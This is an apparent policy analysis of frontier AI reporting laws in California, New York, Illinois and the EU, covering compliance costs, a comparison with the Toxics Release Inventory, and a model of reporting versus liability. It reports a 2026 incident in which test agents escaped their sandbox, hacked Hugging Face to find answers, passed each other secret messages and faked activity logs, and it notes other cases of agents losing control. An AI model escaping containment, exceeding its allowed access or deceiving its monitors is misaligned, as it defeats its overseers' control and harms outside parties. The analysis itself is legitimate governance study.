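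The developer must publish its framework and follow it. It can change the framework, but must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, points out that the law sets no minimum, so a developer could comply with a framework that commits it to almost nothing.

When the developer releases the model, it must publish a transparency report that covers the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. The developer may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity or national security, but must keep the full version for five years. Gluck notes that the law doesn't explicitly require any particular test.

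Every three months, the developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Developers often use their most capable models for research long before they sell them, so this is one of the few duties that apply before release. But SB 53 doesn't specify what the summary should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out this gap and proposes that developers report how long AI agents work without human guidance and what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

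If something goes wrong, the developer may have to file an incident report. The report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was being used internally. The hospital attack probably wouldn't qualify, because a human directed it, the developer never lost control of the model, and the harm was far below the catastrophic threshold.

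Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent audit each year from 2028, while California requires no audit. The auditor will check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The developer will have to publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report, according to National Law Review.

### Four sets of rules

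New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 borrow much of California's law. The EU regulates general-purpose models through its AI Act, and developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, if the model has a link to New York; academic research exempt | Those above a computing threshold; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties for "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations |
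| Main filings | Framework, release report, internal-use summaries, incident reports | Much the same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts every two years | Framework, release report, incident reports, registration, annual audit | Technical documentation; for systemic-risk models, also a framework, model report and incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
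| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

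The penalties differ most. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum penalty is $600 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California.

The states also differ in how easily they can correct a mistake in the law. New York's regulator, the Department of Financial Services, can write detailed rules itself. In California, a state agency can recommend new definitions, but the legislature has to pass them.

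In all three states, only the government can sue over a missing or false report. California does, however, let whistleblowers sue an employer that retaliates against them (National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026)).

### Proposals for a national law

Congress has not enacted a national version of these duties. The Great American AI Act is still a discussion draft, and members introduced two other bills in July 2026. According to Benedetto and Lewis (2026), the bipartisan Frontier Act would require transparency, independent evaluation and incident reports from advanced AI developers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to be able to shut their systems down. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them before then.

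An earlier bill from Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, goes well beyond disclosure and comes close to requiring a licence. MultiState's *California Writes the Playbook for AI Regulation* explains that developers would have to take part in a risk evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and could not deploy a system until they had met the programme's requirements.

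Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft AI safety bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

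The evaluators' duty to report is the main improvement on SB 53, because the government would no longer depend on the developer's own account. The draft, which is still early and private, would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. That would spare Anthropic from complying with several different laws, but it could remove stricter state rules before anyone knows whether the federal ones work.

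### How a report could make a model safer

A developer might take more care because it has to report what it did. In the earlier testing example, a strictly liable developer refused to spend $40 million on standard tests because they would reduce its expected liability by only $30 million. Suppose it now has to publish that it ran no tests, and that it would lose $15 million in profit because customers would leave. Skipping the tests would save $40 million but cost $45 million ($30 million in added expected liability and $15 million in lost profit), so the developer runs them. The reporting requirement changes the decision as long as the lost profit would be more than $10 million.

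However, the developer could instead pay $5 million for a cheaper, superficial test, and a customer reading a short summary might not notice the difference. Arnold and Llerena also warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that a developer has a reason to do a weak risk assessment, or none, if the duty to report depends on having done one and the law sets no minimum for it.

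Outside inspection deals with this better than a written summary. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Since Anthropic had presumably already tried to make the system secure, this is better evidence for audits than for self-written reports.

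Government officials could also use the information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes how reports of new biological or hacking abilities could go to national security experts, who could propose further tests or restrictions. According to the paper, any agency that receives such reports must keep them secure, understand them, have the resources and legal authority to respond, and be independent enough to do so impartially.

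SB 53 relies on a slower version of this process. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. The law is supposed to produce evidence for better rules later. That could work well for risks that grow over several years, but it would do little about a dangerous model due for release next month, since SB 53 gives no agency the power to block the release.

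Customers, investors and employees can also put pressure on a developer, but only if they see the information. They can read the safety framework and the release report, but not the reports that would probably worry them most, because the California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of incidents with the companies' names removed (McGuireWoods (2025)), so a hospital choosing between two models couldn't use it to tell which developer had had an accident.

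Keeping reports confidential is useful because a detailed account of how an AI agent escaped could help someone repeat the attack, and because developers will probably admit more to an agency than to the public. But confidentiality also weakens the pressure from customers and investors, so more of that pressure has to come from officials.

Other developers could also learn from the reports. If one company finds that its agents can escape from a common type of test environment, its rivals need to know quickly. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers should receive safety information from others only if they contribute their own. The shared information would include near misses, where harm could have happened but didn't. None of the three state laws sets up an exchange like this.

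Developers may nevertheless have learned from each other in July 2026. Within weeks of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had left their test environments and got into three outside organisations. Meta later publicised incidents too. OpenAI's disclosure may have led the others to check their records, or only made it easier for them to admit what they already knew.

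### What happened when factories had to publish their pollution

Researchers have studied the US Toxics Release Inventory for longer than almost any other disclosure law. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories that handle enough of a listed chemical have to report how much they release each year, but the law doesn't require them to release less. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures.

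Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999. Pressure from investors may have contributed. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the first inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the EPA published it. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

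It is much harder to say how much of the overall decline the inventory caused. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the EPA was running a voluntary programme to reduce some of the same chemicals. The inventory covered the whole country from the start, so researchers can't compare states with and without it.

Part of the reported decline may not be real. A factory that uses a chemical generally has to report its releases only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. If it cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,500, its reported releases drop to zero, though its actual releases may hardly have changed. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this effect could explain up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts.

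Factories also estimate many of the figures they report. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors. The large drops that companies reported did not always appear in the monitor readings, and the reports for lead and nitric acid looked especially unreliable.

The inventory probably did reduce pollution, but by less than the headline figure. AI developers' risk summaries are harder to compare than factories' figures for pounds of benzene released, because developers can use different tests and thresholds. They are also harder to verify. De Marchi and Hamilton could check the factories' figures against the EPA's own monitors, but only outside evaluators with access to the models could check AI developers' summaries, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to use them.

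### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in was an early test of SB 53, and the law did not require OpenAI to report it, at least according to the agency that receives the reports. The main dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, Arnold and Llerena, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site:

- In May, OpenAI detected irregular activity by its agents.
- From 11 to 13 July, the agents attacked Hugging Face.
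- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.
- On 21 July, OpenAI announced this publicly.

OpenAI had switched off some safety filters to measure how well its models could hack. It gave the models a set of hacking problems in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

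SB 53 covered this only if it met the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which New York and Illinois copied. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four types require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

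In July, Arnold and Llerena weren't sure that the agents had deceived anyone. METR's investigation, published in late August, makes deception easier to argue, because it found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The exception for tests might not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. It is harder to tell whether the incident showed an increased risk of catastrophe. The limited damage, a long way from 50 deaths, suggests that it didn't, but the definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human involvement, as hundreds of agents did in this incident.

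California's emergency office took the narrower view. At a hearing on 10 August, before METR published its findings, the office's deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold".

The New York and Illinois laws weren't yet in force. The EU's rules were more likely to apply, since OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which asks developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. But the duties apply to models on the European market, and one of the two models in the attack was unreleased. Reports to the EU's AI Office are also confidential, so the public might not know if OpenAI had filed one.

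A clearer duty to report might not have led OpenAI to disclose the incident any sooner. It went public one day after finding out, while California's law would have allowed 15 days. The longer delay was between the attack and its discovery, which a reporting deadline doesn't shorten because the deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. According to KQED, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI has since asked California to require developers to monitor models for this kind of behaviour during training and testing (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). That would be a safety rule as well as a reporting rule, and it would address the cause of the delay more directly than a shorter deadline.

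OpenAI also had little choice about going public, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack. The public waited much longer when no victim made an announcement. Mission Local describes a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI's connection to it became public only in September, when Reuters reported it. SB 53 didn't cover that incident either. The law probably also doesn't cover the June access to an Australian Medicare portal, because exposing private health records isn't bodily injury.

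A legal duty would have added the most in these cases, but California's definition excludes them. The definition was broader before late amendments, which, according to a California State Assembly analysis, limited some types of incident to those causing actual harm and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Even a mandatory report on the July attack could have been only a few sentences long. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would have needed to know, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, and whether earlier incidents should have warned OpenAI. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research answered some of these questions, within limits OpenAI set. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's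 safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

### SB 53's first year

Nobody outside the state government can say how many incident reports developers filed in 2026, because the reports are confidential and the first summary isn't due until 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

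In the first prominent accusation, reported by Fortune in February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. A developer that writes its own rules can benefit from making them vague, because a prosecutor then has to prove what they meant.

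There is no public sign that California has fined anyone under SB 53. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, has used broader powers instead. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, served OpenAI with a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) at the end of September, and sued the company on 16 November. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, which both long predate SB 53. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up profits from the practices he calls dangerous, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

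Bonta's office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has published technical and independent reports and will keep cooperating, and that every major developer faces the same problem. No court has tested the allegations. If they are even roughly right, the state didn't get the detailed information it wanted about dozens of incidents.

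Other states have had to ask for information too. Iowa led 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and Alabama issued a subpoena three weeks later. A reporting law with a wider definition could have given them all the same facts.

California's agencies are also still learning how to use the information they receive. The Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, has begun to hire people who know about AI, including Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*. Bonta told Reuters in *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) that he was setting up an AI accountability programme. But expertise doesn't give either office the power to order a fix. Americans for Responsible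 Innovation notes that SB 53 doesn't require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use.

The state also has no regular way to check whether a report is true, so it depends partly on employees to expose false ones. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer who noticed strange traffic from a test environment might not be protected. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow coverage to late amendments.

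Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. The bill's annual audits might have found the weak test environment beforehand, but nobody can test this, and Wiener was running for Congress when he spoke to Mission Local. Since the incident, Governor Newsom has signed two bills meant to strengthen AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

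Arnold and Llerena propose a simpler change to the reporting rules. Developers would report events that reveal a security failure or something unexpected about a model's abilities, even if nobody was hurt. They could send a brief notice while still containing the problem and a full account afterwards. An agency could demand missing details and revise the list of reportable events. Under such a rule, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the July break-in, and probably the German incident once it knew its agents were involved.

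## What reporting costs AI developers

A wider duty to report incidents, like the one Arnold and Llerena propose, would give officials more information but also create more work for developers. Reporting can cost a developer money in four ways. Its employees spend time preparing documents. It may have to run tests or pay for audits it would otherwise have skipped. Competitors may learn something useful from what it publishes, and economists call the resulting loss of profit a proprietary cost. The developer may also have to delay releasing a finished model until the report is ready. The published estimates cover only staff time, tests and audits, and all are rough.

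### Staff time

The only official American estimate of reporting time for frontier developers appears to come from a proposed rule that never took effect. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that companies notify it every quarter if they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquire a very large computing cluster. They would then have had 30 days to answer questions about their security, their safety tests and who held the model weights. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2024), this would take a total of 5,000 hours a year across all the affected companies, of which there were between zero and 15. The department didn't explain how it arrived at that figure or convert it into dollars. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.

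In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, divided the 5,000 hours among 15 companies and got 333 hours each, the lowest figure per company that the estimate allows. If only five companies had been over the threshold, each would have needed 1,000 hours.

Three business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the department that the 5,000-hour estimate was far too low. They represent companies that would have had to comply, so they had a reason to complain, but they may still have been right. In the trade press, the chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company that wouldn't have had to report anything put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company that would.

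Official estimates of the time and money that paperwork takes are often too low or too high. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reviewed 200 of these estimates. It found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

Rinehart prompted three language models to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours the Commerce Department's rule would take in its first year. ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140. He concluded from this and similar tests that official figures are probably too low. The evidence is weak for the Commerce Department's rule, because one estimate was below the official 333 hours and another was only 14% above it. The larger gaps came from California privacy rules that could apply to more than 52,000 ordinary businesses. His totals for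 those rules run to billions of dollars, but they don't indicate what a handful of frontier developers would pay.

Rinehart later used the same method on New York's RAISE Act. His *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) reports estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. New York has since rewritten the law. The version he tested required annual audits, which the final one doesn't. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original also applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, while the final version goes by revenue. Nobody seems to have published an estimate in hours for the final version or for California's SB 53.

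The language models' estimates are guesses, because no developer has published how long this work takes. Their highest estimate for the Commerce Department's rule was four times their lowest. The models can also get the arithmetic wrong. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an answer from Claude that a user shared online, gives a total of 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 in each later year, but the items it lists add up to 1,900 to 2,600 hours in the first year and 800 to 1,115 in each later year.

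The estimates are still useful as a rough guide to scale. They all suggest that a developer would need hundreds of hours or a few thousand.

### Tests and audits

The most detailed European estimate comes from The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) priced a draft of the AI Act from the European Parliament, which was the strictest version under negotiation at the time. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it estimated three costs:

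- €644,000 for additional tests by the developer's own staff
- €410,000 for an outside evaluation
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system

The total is about €1.4 million. The Future Society based the cost of the staff tests on five people working for three months at San Francisco salaries, and assumed that larger models would take longer. It estimated the price of the outside evaluation from interviews and costs in comparable industries, because the academics and nonprofits that evaluated models in 2023 weren't charging market prices. The documentation figure comes from the European Commission's estimate for a different group of AI systems.

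The Future Society, which recommended stricter rules in the same memo, calculated that €1.4 million was 0.07% of the €2 billion investment needed to build such a model. This comparison makes the cost look small because the €2 billion includes buying all the chips, which a developer can use again for later models. *SB 53 FAQs* puts the cost of a single training run of this size in the high tens of millions of dollars. The same tests and documents would cost roughly 2% of an $80 million training run.

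California's law would not impose most of that cost because it doesn't require any particular test. Illinois will add an audit requirement in 2028, but no auditor has published a price for the audit. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the requirement "relatively modest" because the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework, not what the model can do or whether its safeguards are good enough. The audit should therefore cost less than testing a model.

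A shortage of auditors could raise the price of audits. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 delayed its annual audit requirement until 2030 to give what the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) called a "nascent industry" time to grow. Illinois will require annual audits starting in 2028.

The price of an audit will also depend on what the developer has promised. An auditor could take just an afternoon to check a vague promise to "consider" outside testing. To check a promise of three weeks of outside testing before every release, the auditor would have to go through the records of each release. A developer could therefore cut its audit bill by promising less, but this would also make the audit less useful.

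### A worked example

A developer with revenue of $500 million, the level at which the heavier state duties begin, would spend $500,000 a year on reporting if the work took its employees 2,500 hours at $200 an hour. That rate is about $400,000 a year for a full-time employee. The table also shows the cost with the highest of Rinehart's estimates, and then with an audit. The first audit price is The Future Society's figure for an outside evaluation, worth about $450,000 at the time. The second is invented and deliberately high.

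| | Yearly cost | Share of $500 million revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 hours | $500,000 | 0.1% |
| 2,810 hours | $562,000 | 0.11% |
| 2,810 hours and a $450,000 audit | About $1 million | 0.2% |
| 2,810 hours and a $5 million audit | About $5.6 million | 1.1% |

A company of this size could afford even the cost in the last row, although many AI developers lose money and would have to pay it out of investors' funds. A $1 million bill would be 0.005% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion. The cost hardly grows with company size, so it would matter most to small developers. But the state laws exempt them from most of the duties, and few startups can afford a training run large enough for the laws to apply.

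The dollar figures could understate the burden of reporting if the work falls on people who are hard to replace. A developer may have only a few employees who understand its model's hacking ability well enough to summarise the risk. If they spend a month writing reports, they can't use that time for testing.

### Work that developers already did

Some of these hours go into work that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing. They published system cards, which describe a model's tests and limits, before any state required them to. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), developers whose system cards contain the required information count as complying with California's rules on release reports. If 60% of the 2,500 hours went into documents the developer would have written anyway, the law would add only 1,000 hours, or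 $200,000.

Supporters of the laws have made the same point. Alex Bores, the assemblymember who wrote the RAISE Act, said it would require few changes from what most AI companies were doing. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. This suggests OpenAI doesn't expect the audit to be very expensive, though a large developer might also welcome a cost that hurts smaller rivals more.

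A reporting law takes away a developer's freedom to stop reporting. If fiercer competition made a developer want to publish less about its tests, the law would prevent it from saving money that way. The cost the law adds could therefore rise over time even if the law stayed the same.

### Several laws at once

Developers will soon have to comply with laws in three states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state rules, while Crowell & Moring thinks the three states have in effect created a national standard. Both are partly right, because a developer can reuse most of its documents across states but has to meet different deadlines and deal with different agencies.

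After a serious incident in 2027, a developer might have to notify agencies in California, New York and Illinois. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), Illinois also requires a report to its attorney general. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois would in practice apply in California too, because a developer that has already written its report has little reason to wait the 15 days California allows.

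If New York and Illinois each added 20% to the 2,500 hours in the example, the total would be 3,500 hours, or $700,000. If each state required completely separate work, the total would be 7,500 hours, or $1.5 million, which is 0.3% of the developer's revenue. Illinois cities such as Chicago can't add their own requirements because the state has reserved AI regulation for itself, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

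The EU's rules probably add more to developers' costs than a third state's rules do, because they differ more from the other states' rules. RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* explains that American companies that want to sell in the EU have to meet its testing and reporting requirements whatever the United States decides. Companies send that information directly to regulators, so they may have to write a separate version for the public.

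### Release delay

Nobody appears to have measured how long any of these laws delays a release. The release report alone need not cause a delay. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that New York requires the report by the time of release, so employees can write it while others are still testing the model.

Additional tests could take much longer. The Future Society assumed that its five-person team would need more than five months to test a model trained with 10^26 operations. If the team started only when the model was ready, testing would delay the release by more than five months. A developer could shorten the delay by hiring more testers or testing early versions during training.

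Even a short delay in releasing a model could cost more than all the paperwork. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a month in profit until a better one replaced it. Holding it back for two weeks would cost about $5 million, ten times the $500,000 for staff time in the example. Five months would cost $50 million, although the tests themselves cost less than €1 million. Estimates that count only hours and salaries could therefore leave out the largest cost of a law that requires tests before release.

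### What competitors can learn

A safety report could help a developer's competitors. If it shows that a model has suddenly become much better at hacking, rivals will learn that some new training method works, and may look for it. No one has estimated this cost in dollars for AI developers. The state laws' confidentiality and redaction rules should limit it.

The best evidence on proprietary costs concerns financial reports. In *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (2019), Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke studied the European rules that make limited-liability companies publish their accounts. The 2025 revision covers up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018.

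EU countries can exempt smaller private companies from most of these rules. An exempt company still has to prepare full accounts for its owners, but in many countries it publishes only a shortened balance sheet. Other companies also have to publish their income and a report on their strategy, risks and research. The study therefore measures the effect of competitors seeing the information, not the cost of preparing it.

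Each country chooses its own size limits for the exemption, and the same limit affects some industries more than others. With a limit of 50 employees, for example, more companies must publish in an industry that needs many workers. Breuer and colleagues used these differences to compare industries where many companies had to publish with industries where few did. Company sizes might also differ between countries for unrelated reasons, so the researchers applied each country's limits to the same Europe-wide spread of company sizes. Their data on innovation came from a confidential survey, so companies had little reason to hide what they were doing.

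When the rules covered an extra 10 percentage points of the companies in an industry:

- the share of companies that introduced something new fell by 1.8 points, or about 5% of the average share
- the average company's spending on innovation fell by 16%
- total spending on innovation in the industry didn't fall

The exact size of the first effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the study estimated it at 3%, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Mandated Financial Disclosure Leads to Fewer Innovative Companies* (2022).

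The average could fall without the total falling because Breuer and colleagues measured the average in percentage terms, which gives a small company as much weight as a large one. Suppose nine small companies spend €1 million each on innovation and a large one spends €91 million. If three of the small companies stop and the large one raises its spending to €94 million, the total stays at €100 million, but only seven of the ten companies are still innovating.

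The study found such a shift, with companies of at least 250 employees spending more in total and smaller ones spending less. The share of innovating companies fell by 1.8 percentage points. It would have fallen by 2.3 if some companies hadn't benefited from reading the accounts of their competitors, suppliers and customers. Companies developed fewer innovations of their own, including fewer that were new to the whole market, but they imitated others as much as before.

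Germany provided a second test. Until 2007 it barely enforced the rules, and only 5% to 10% of limited-liability companies complied. After a reform, more than 90% did, and over 900,000 companies' accounts became public for the first time. Innovation then declined in the local markets where the reform affected the most companies. In this case even total spending fell, mainly in markets with only one or two companies, which had been able to hide how profitable they were. Profit margins also fell, which suggests that competitors were using the information, and not just that companies had stopped duplicating each other's research. The reform came shortly before the worst of the financial crisis, but Breuer and colleagues report that tighter credit doesn't explain the results.

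### How far this applies to safety reports

Akerman, a law firm, loosely compares the Illinois law to securities law because both make companies disclose information and leave the public to judge it. Like securities disclosures, safety reports could also help competitors. If a developer publishes a good method for catching AI agents that misbehave, its rivals can copy it without paying for the research. The developer loses an advantage and may do less of this research in future. But the industry as a whole might not do less, and more models would have the protection.

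The size of the European effects doesn't apply to AI safety reporting. A company's accounts can reveal a profitable market nobody else had noticed, whereas every AI developer already knows that people will pay for chatbots and programming tools. Safety reports mostly describe risks and safeguards, and developers can black out the most valuable details. Many German companies also went from publishing almost nothing to publishing full accounts, which is a much bigger change than a new law makes for a developer that already publishes system cards.

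AI reporting laws might shift innovation towards smaller companies, the opposite of what happened in Europe. Europe's largest companies always had to publish their accounts, so stricter rules gave them information about smaller rivals without making them publish more themselves. The state AI laws put the heaviest duties on the largest developers, and a smaller developer can read OpenAI's safety framework without having to publish its own. Breuer and colleagues couldn't tell whether innovation moved to large companies because of how Europe set its exemptions or because disclosure hurts small companies more. If disclosure does hurt small companies more, extending the full duties to small AI developers could concentrate the industry in fewer companies.

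Lucas Mahieux, an accounting scholar at Tilburg University, compares voluntary and mandatory disclosure in a theoretical model, which he summarises in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Financial Disclosure on Firm Innovation*. Two companies each choose between an old method and a risky new one, and each can learn from the other's results. If both have to publish, each has a reason to let the other take the risk first. When managers also care about their company's share price, voluntary disclosure leads to better investment decisions than a mandate, because managers are more willing to try something new if they can hide a failure. The companies still learn from each other's successes, which managers are happy to announce. For AI safety, however, failures are often the most important thing to report. A law that let developers keep quiet about an agent's escape would protect their willingness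 to experiment, but officials and other developers would not be warned.

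## Why liability may slow development more than reporting

A developer can save a lot of money under a liability rule by holding back a risky model, but hardly any under a reporting law. Its expected liability grows with the harm the model could cause, and shrinks if the developer spends another month making the model safer. A report takes roughly the same work whether the model is harmless or could shut down hospitals, and the developer has to write it no matter when it releases the model. The cost of liability is also harder to predict. Liability could therefore delay a dangerous model by months, and a report by only a few days.

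Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, sees an advantage in tying liability to harm. Lawmakers who disagree about how dangerous AI is don't have to settle the question, because developers pay more only if their models do more harm. He also points out that strict liability involves no compliance work that could vary by state. A developer whose models never hurt anyone might therefore spend less under strict liability than under three states' reporting laws.

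### How long a developer would wait

Suppose a developer has a model ready to sell but can hold it back for t months to find and fix problems. Each month costs it D in lost profit. The chance of serious harm starts at p and falls by the same proportion every month, reaching p·e^(−kt) after t months. A higher k means that the work reduces the risk faster. H is again the size of the harm, and s is the share of it that the developer expects to pay for. The developer's total cost is

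D·t + s·p·H·e^(−kt)

Waiting is worthwhile as long as expected liability falls faster than lost profit rises. Expected liability falls at a rate of k·s·p·H·e^(−kt) a month, so the developer should release the model when this equals D. Solving for t gives the best delay:

t = ln(k·s·p·H / D) / k

If the result is negative, the developer should release the model immediately.

Suppose, using invented values, that waiting costs $100 million a month, the chance of harm is 1%, the harm would be $50 billion, and k is 0.5, so that each month of work removes about 39% of the remaining risk. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm starts with an expected liability of $500 million. The first month of waiting reduces that liability by $197 million and the second by $119 million, both more than the $100 million a month of waiting costs. A third month would reduce it by only $72 million. The best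 delay under the formula is 1.8 months.

If the same developer expects to pay for only 20% of the harm, its expected liability starts at $100 million. Waiting a month would save it only $39 million, so it releases the model immediately. With these values, liability delays release only if the developer expects to pay for more than 40% of the harm.

A reporting duty might delay any release by three days, perhaps because an employee has to finish the report after the last test. That delay would cost the developer about $10 million in lost profit, however dangerous the model was.

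| Possible harm | What the developer expects to pay | Delay from liability | Delay from reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 20% | None | 3 days |
| $50 billion | All of it | 1.8 months | 3 days |
| $500 billion | At most $100 billion | 3.2 months | 3 days |
| $500 billion | All of it | 6.4 months | 3 days |

Liability delays development much more than reporting does in every case but one. When the developer expects to pay for little of the harm, reporting causes more delay.

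The delay grows more slowly than the harm. Ten times the harm leads to about three and a half times the delay, because each doubling of the harm adds 1.4 months. A limit on what the developer can pay also limits the delay. A developer with $100 billion would wait 3.2 months for a possible harm of $100 billion, and the same 3.2 months for one of $10 trillion.

For liability to delay a release, waiting also has to make the model safer. If k were 0.1, a month of work would remove about 10% of the risk in the $50 billion example and save less than $50 million, so even a fully liable developer would release immediately. If k were 2, the work would go faster and the developer would need only 1.2 months. A developer that doesn't know how to fix a dangerous model gains little by delaying it and has to decide whether to release it at all.

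### When the developer cancels the release

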